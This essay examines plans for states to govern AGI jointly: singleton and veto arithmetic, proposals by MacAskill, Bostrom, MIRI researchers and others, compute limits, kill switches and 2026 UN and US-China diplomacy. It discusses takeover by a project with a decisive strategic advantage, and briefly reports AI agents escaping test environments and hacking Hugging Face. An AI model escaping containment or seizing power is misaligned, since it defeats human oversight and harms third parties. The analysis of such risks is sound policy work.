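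Part of the result holds even if the members' decisions are not independent. If each of the five accepts with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them accept ranges from 50%, if no two ever refuse the same proposal, to 90%, if they always refuse together. For two members the range is 80% to 90%. Unless it changes how the other members vote, adding a veto can only lower the chance of agreement or leave it unchanged.

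Whether this is a fault depends on what happens when the group does nothing. For a surveillance system that a government could abuse, Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before it operates. A refusal there leaves people's privacy intact, but if a member is secretly building a dangerous AI system, a refusal to act lets it continue. Having no joint rule is also risky. If five states each have a 10% chance of releasing such a system, again independently, the chance that at least one does is 41%, and Bostrom points out that this chance approaches certainty as the number of actors grows.

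### The first AGI project as a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar apply these ideas to AGI in *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, January 2026). They call it work in progress and hold its recommendations weakly.

They assume that developers can align AGI, meaning they can make it pursue the goals they choose. Somebody must then choose those goals. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final word, including when the AGI's written instructions are unclear or need changing. The board would then control the AGI and, by default, the systems it builds.

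If a large intelligence explosion turned AGI into superintelligence, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly stopped it. It could automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent them from building their own superintelligence. The project would then decide what happened to the world, including whether to hand power back to governments or publish its models. By Bostrom's definition it would be a singleton, even if nobody had set out to create one.

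Whether an AGI project becomes a world government depends largely on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, whether the project can manage without outside help, and who owns it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can watch it and seize control. A national project would be harder to stop, though other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they received a copy of the AGI. An international project would have more military power and fewer enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain. These features would make it hard to attack, but also more likely to become a world government.

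MacAskill and Hadshar accept that risk because they fear autocracy more. A company's AGI might obey its chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. Governments have more legitimacy, and several governments could check one another. If each country has a 20% chance of a leader with authoritarian ambitions, and four such leaders would have to cooperate to take over, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The same need for unanimity makes agreement among five veto holders difficult. The calculation assumes that the countries' risks are independent, which is doubtful if authoritarian politics spreads between them. The protection also depends on how many countries a takeover requires. If one country holds a majority of the votes, it may be able to take over alone, however many others belong.

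They prefer a coalition of democracies to a project open to every country, for three reasons. First, the United States would be unlikely to surrender so much power to the whole world, and pressing it to do so might lead it to build AGI alone. Second, they think the moral gain from including every country would be modest. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, but going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. This measure is crude because a coalition of similar countries could leave out whole traditions of thought. Third, they worry that a global project would be more authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The survey did not cover China or Russia,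 which are its most important omissions.

MacAskill and Hadshar name the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia as the most likely members. Only two of these have permanent seats on the Security Council. France is missing, although it is a democracy. A coalition like this would probably agree more easily than the P5, but it would leave out two nuclear-armed rivals with reason to fear it. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that excluded countries might steal the AGI, neglect safety in order to catch up, or bomb the project. They propose offering these countries large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. The assurances would be hard to make credible, because a project with a decisive strategic advantage could break them without consequences.

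They would also give each country a fixed share of the votes, weighted to reflect its size. Equal votes for every country would give each citizen of a small state far more influence than each American. Votes based on current population would encourage countries to race to create citizens, since digital minds or artificial wombs could make populations grow very quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that fixed shares could become badly disproportionate. The Security Council's permanent seats, assigned in 1945, already illustrate this problem.

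### An interim singleton

Partly for this reason, MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangement to be temporary. Member countries would bind themselves to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

An expiry date is difficult to reconcile with Bostrom's point that a singleton might be perpetually stable. Intelsat's members had their own governments and armies and could leave. A singleton can by definition defeat any challenge to its supremacy, so no outside power could make it keep to its deadline. Its members would have to insist on the deadline, and those with the largest share of the votes would have the least reason to. Much less was at stake in the review conference that the UN Charter promised,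 and that conference still has not met.

The rule for a failed renegotiation would matter as much as the date. If the old arrangement continued until members agreed on a new one, any country that liked its share could block a change, a "reverse veto" like the one the United States and Britain had over the Iraq sanctions. If the arrangement lapsed instead, someone would still physically control the AGI. A deadline would be more believable if the AGI stopped obeying the board when the term ended, or if the members kept enough separate power to force a new bargain. But if they kept that much power, the project would not yet be a full singleton.

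### Objections to any singleton

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that unifying the world could be a greater danger than the threats used to justify it. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why totalitarian regimes did not last longer. Nazi Germany fell only because it was defeated in war. The Soviet Union and China became milder because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less committed. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by shutting out the world, but it would then fall behind and might eventually be unable to defend itself. A totalitarian world government would not face this problem, because there would be no freer countries for its officials to see and no rivals to fall behind. Caplan adds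 that a world split among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, so his warning also applies to a directorate whose members were all dictatorships.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last at least another thousand, at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These are frank guesses, but anyone who accepted them and thought such a regime as bad as extinction would support world government only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about 25 percentage points. Caplan grants that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but thinks people exaggerate most threats to human survival.

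In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom replied that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that any world government would probably begin democratically, but answered that it could decay later, when no free countries would remain outside it. Bostrom also suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country or bloc subdue the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the discovery before the country or bloc that made it could remake world politics. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States did, which supports Caplan. An intelligence explosion would undermine his argument only if it finished before rivals could copy it, and MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody yet knows whether it would.

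Robin Hanson, another economist, worries less about tyranny than about the loss of competition. *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* compares a world government to a person who has to get through every month without a suicidal mood. Even a small yearly chance of a fatal decision becomes a serious risk over a long enough future. When one of many powers destroys itself, others take its place and resources, but nobody would replace a world government. One reader replied that governments build in delays, so a destructive mood has to outlast several elections. Another pointed out that the nuclear powers already threaten everyone, and that a world government could reduce the number of parties able to launch a nuclear attack.

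A world government could also fail more slowly, by decaying. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that large software systems, legal codes, firms and empires tend to become more tangled and harder to change as they age, while competitive industries keep innovating. He leaves open whether global governance would rot or keep innovating, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough. The law professor Ilya Somin adds, in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad. Bostrom answers such worries by suggesting that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself. This would protect people only as long as the singleton allowed it, whereas a separate country needs no such permission.

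In November 2018, Hanson posted *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to a draft of Bostrom's vulnerability argument. Hanson wrote that anyone looking for new reasons to strengthen governance should look equally hard for new reasons against it. Hanson had also seen no data showing that individuals or small groups were becoming able to do more damage. The lack of data is a fair challenge to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but Bostrom's paper argues only that it might become so. Caplan and Hanson tend to compare world government with a world that muddles through. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, objected to that comparison because "there are also risks of anarchy".

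In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson expects a world government eventually but thinks that existing forms of government could not run one for long. He worries about a competent government with the wrong goal, such as preserving itself while keeping its residents content. He has in mind a government run by futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. AGI could supply the same competence, and the incompetence of large governments would then no longer be a safeguard against a directorate that controlled it.

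## Plans for states to control AGI jointly, 2023 to 2026

Researchers proposed a single multinational AGI consortium as early as October 2023. Four plans published in 2025 and 2026 go further into who would decide and who would enforce the rules, and none of them puts the P5 in charge. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the same two countries to build advanced AI together. MacAskill (2026), in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would have the United States and eight allies found a joint project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to companies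 and let governments and individuals everywhere buy shares.

| Plan | Members | Voting rule | What it forbids | What binds the strongest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, then as many states as possible | Both must agree | Training above 10^24 operations; research towards superintelligence | The other's veto, spying and threat of force |
| Goldstein and Salib | United States and China | None given | Nothing | Equal access to the same model |
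| MacAskill (Forethought) | Nine founders; others may buy in | Votes by share, 52% American | Unapproved training above 10^27 operations | Two-thirds rule, kill switches |
| Bostrom | Shareholders in any country | Company votes, under the host country's law | Whatever the host government bans | Property law, assets abroad |

### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with methods like today's would probably kill everyone. They want AI development to stop short of superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years,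 so they argue that the halt must be worldwide.

The limits count the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or add more than 10^23 to a model that already exists.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must submit their code and data beforehand and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must each agree in writing.
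- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, every country would declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cheat would gain little from hiding a small cluster. The agreement also bans research into more powerful general AI, and relies on intelligence agencies, interviews and protected whistleblowers to detect such research.

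An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Other powerful states might join later, but Scher and colleagues want few members so that the rules can change quickly. If the two disagree, the existing limits stay in force, so a deadlock is safer than in the Security Council, where it usually means that nobody acts. A deadlock could still undo an emergency change, because the head of the technical staff can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

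Surprise inspections also need both votes, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft therefore lets each country rely on its own spies and act alone. Any member with credible evidence of a violation could impose sanctions, sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The precedents cited include the 1998 air strikes on Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that China or the United States would keep such a promise after an attack on its own soil.

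A country may leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains open to attack if it then pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that similar pressure did not stop North Korea. They mention a stronger mechanism that would let each of the two countries permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave it out of the draft. They say that no government is yet willing to sign.

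### How long a limit on computing would last

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them with considerably fewer. A model trained with close to 10^26 operations would still be about a hundred times over the limit in the draft agreement.

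The gap would shrink, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and 10^22, the level at which monitoring starts, in a little over eight. A single good idea could shorten that time, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. The draft therefore bans research as well as training, but new ideas are much harder for inspectors to find than large data centres.

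In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because dangerous training may soon fit on unmonitored clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a statement about "most" models doesn't rule out that the strongest ones used more computing power. This is fair, but the statement also covered some of the models that had advanced the frontier.

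Limits could instead track what a model has learned. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would still work if algorithms improved, but inspectors would have to test the model itself because they could not check the limit by counting chips.

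### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib think that neither the United States nor China will agree to halt AI development, because AI could bring cures and wealth as well as weapons. Their alternative relies on the fact that models are software and can be copied at almost no cost. If both countries always had the same best model, neither could use it to dominate the other. But neither could trust the other's promise to share, since each could keep a better model secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek.

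The joint laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two governments would also take roughly equal shares of the computing power for running the models, because a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies as the other would still dominate.

Goldstein and Salib do not say how the two governments would settle a disagreement, such as whether a new model was safe enough to train. They also do not say where the computers would be located, which matters because the host country could seize them. No rule would stop either country from running a secret laboratory alongside the joint one. The plan relies instead on the joint laboratory having the best researchers and the most money, so that a secret rival would fall behind. That might not hold if a small team could copy the joint laboratory's methods and add one improvement. Even if the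 plan worked, it would preserve a balance between two powers rather than create a collective singleton.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that gave member states votes according to their investment. The nine founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need its approval to train any other model with more than 10^27 operations. Non-members that respected this limit would receive benefits, including a share of the profits, and those that did not would lose all AI-related trade. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of the limit, so the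 project would have to lower it, as the draft treaty allows, to come close to a monopoly.

Ownership determines the votes:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

If countries hold and vote all the shares, the United States has 52% of the votes. Ordinary decisions need more than half, so it can pass them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, or 66.7%, so none can pass without the United States, but it needs another 14.7 points. The other founders have 15 between them, so it needs almost all of their votes or some from countries outside the founding group. Those outside countries could hold at most 33%, just too little to block a decision that all the founders support.

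Companies and individuals may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, or if nobody had bought it yet, only 77% of the shares would carry votes. The United States, with 52%, would then hold 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. It could meet the threshold by itself unless the treaty counts two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes. But major decisions also need the support of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four can block them.

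The United States could block major decisions, which include the choice of developer, the values built into the AI, the release of models, changes to the treaty and enforcement. It could therefore block enforcement against itself, as a permanent member of the Security Council can. MacAskill relies on physical controls to make up for this. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the data centres. The founders would each keep part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree to unlock it. These controls would work best before the project used the model. Once the model was running in American data centres, the United States might find a way to copy it or disable the switches. Its allies would then have lost these controls over a project that could become a world government.

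MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. China could buy shares later, and he leaves Taiwan out too, to make that easier. But China would have far less power than its veto gives it in the Security Council. Forethought also compares the plan with a global project led by the UN, which would have more legitimacy and be more likely to include China. MacAskill considers a UN-led project less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. He does not elaborate, but any permanent member could veto sanctions or the use of force on the project's behalf.

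### Shareholders instead of a directorate

Bostrom doubts that states could negotiate a new organisation in time. In his model, one or more companies would develop AGI under the law of a host country, probably the United States. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares might carry 1,000 votes and others one, and the company could reserve those with more votes for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules.

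The host government could still ban a product or stop development, and the main danger is that it would seize a company that became enormously valuable. Bostrom hopes to prevent this with laws and treaties against nationalisation, data centres abroad, and rich and powerful shareholders who would lose money. He also describes a shared kill switch. Several countries would hold keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and at least four messages were required, it would take six countries to stop the data centres. No country could therefore block them alone, as each P5 member can block a Security Council resolution.

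Share ownership is very unequal, but Bostrom compares it with what he sees as the realistic alternative, an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he puts such a project at 0.96 and world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Share ownership is thus slightly more equal, though someone with no savings would get nothing directly from either. Bostrom also accepts that China would probably continue its own programme, though perhaps with less urgency. The model's chief advantage is that it could start at once, since private companies with investors already lead the field.

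### Where the developers are

Only two of the five permanent members have companies at or near the frontier of AI. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which are some months behind. France has Mistral, a smaller developer. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Russia has no developer close to the leaders. Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN, makes most of the advanced chips.

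Governments owned the nuclear weapons, but no government is known to run its own frontier AI project, so a directorate would have to control companies as well as states.

### What the five have said in the Security Council

The Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, at Britain's initiative. China supported a central role for the UN in setting principles. Russia questioned whether anyone understood the risks well enough to treat AI as a threat to international stability. The United States under President Biden convened another meeting in December 2024. In September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

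On 23 September 2026 France convened what Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. That July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarises what each of the five said:

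- France urged states to write common rules within the UN and create a system of global governance.
- China called for cooperation and for equal attention to development and security.
- Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe, make companies more open and prepare for accidents.
- Russia wanted humans to keep control of AI, but with each state deciding on the controls for itself.
- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

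Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia and the United States both want the controls to remain national.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke, and asked for more than their own government would accept. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Neither suggested that the Council run AI development. The Council returned to AI on 24 November to discuss drones and AI in war. According to UN News' *Security Council LIVE*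 (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

### The United States and China

American opposition to global control hardened during 2026. In June Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In July Trump said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period", a remark quoted by the head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026). By September he was calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Xi Jinping had called for measures against AI risks in July, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international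 oversight within the UN. China gives up little by taking that position while the United States is certain to refuse.

The United States and China have nevertheless dealt with each other directly. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Before the visit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

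The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's new name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing kept the term AI and said "in November". Neither statement mentioned limits on training, inspections or penalties. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. A channel for incidents is among the early steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, but it falls far short of the joint veto over training that they propose.

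### What one government did alone

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied.

The US government alone kept two of the world's strongest models off the market for nineteen days, without a treaty, a foreign vote or a Security Council resolution. No international body has done as much. Foreign shareholders in Bostrom's model would have to worry about this kind of power, since the host government acted within its own law and did not have to seize the company. Export controls worked quickly because Anthropic is an American company, but Washington could not have ordered DeepSeek to withdraw a model in China.
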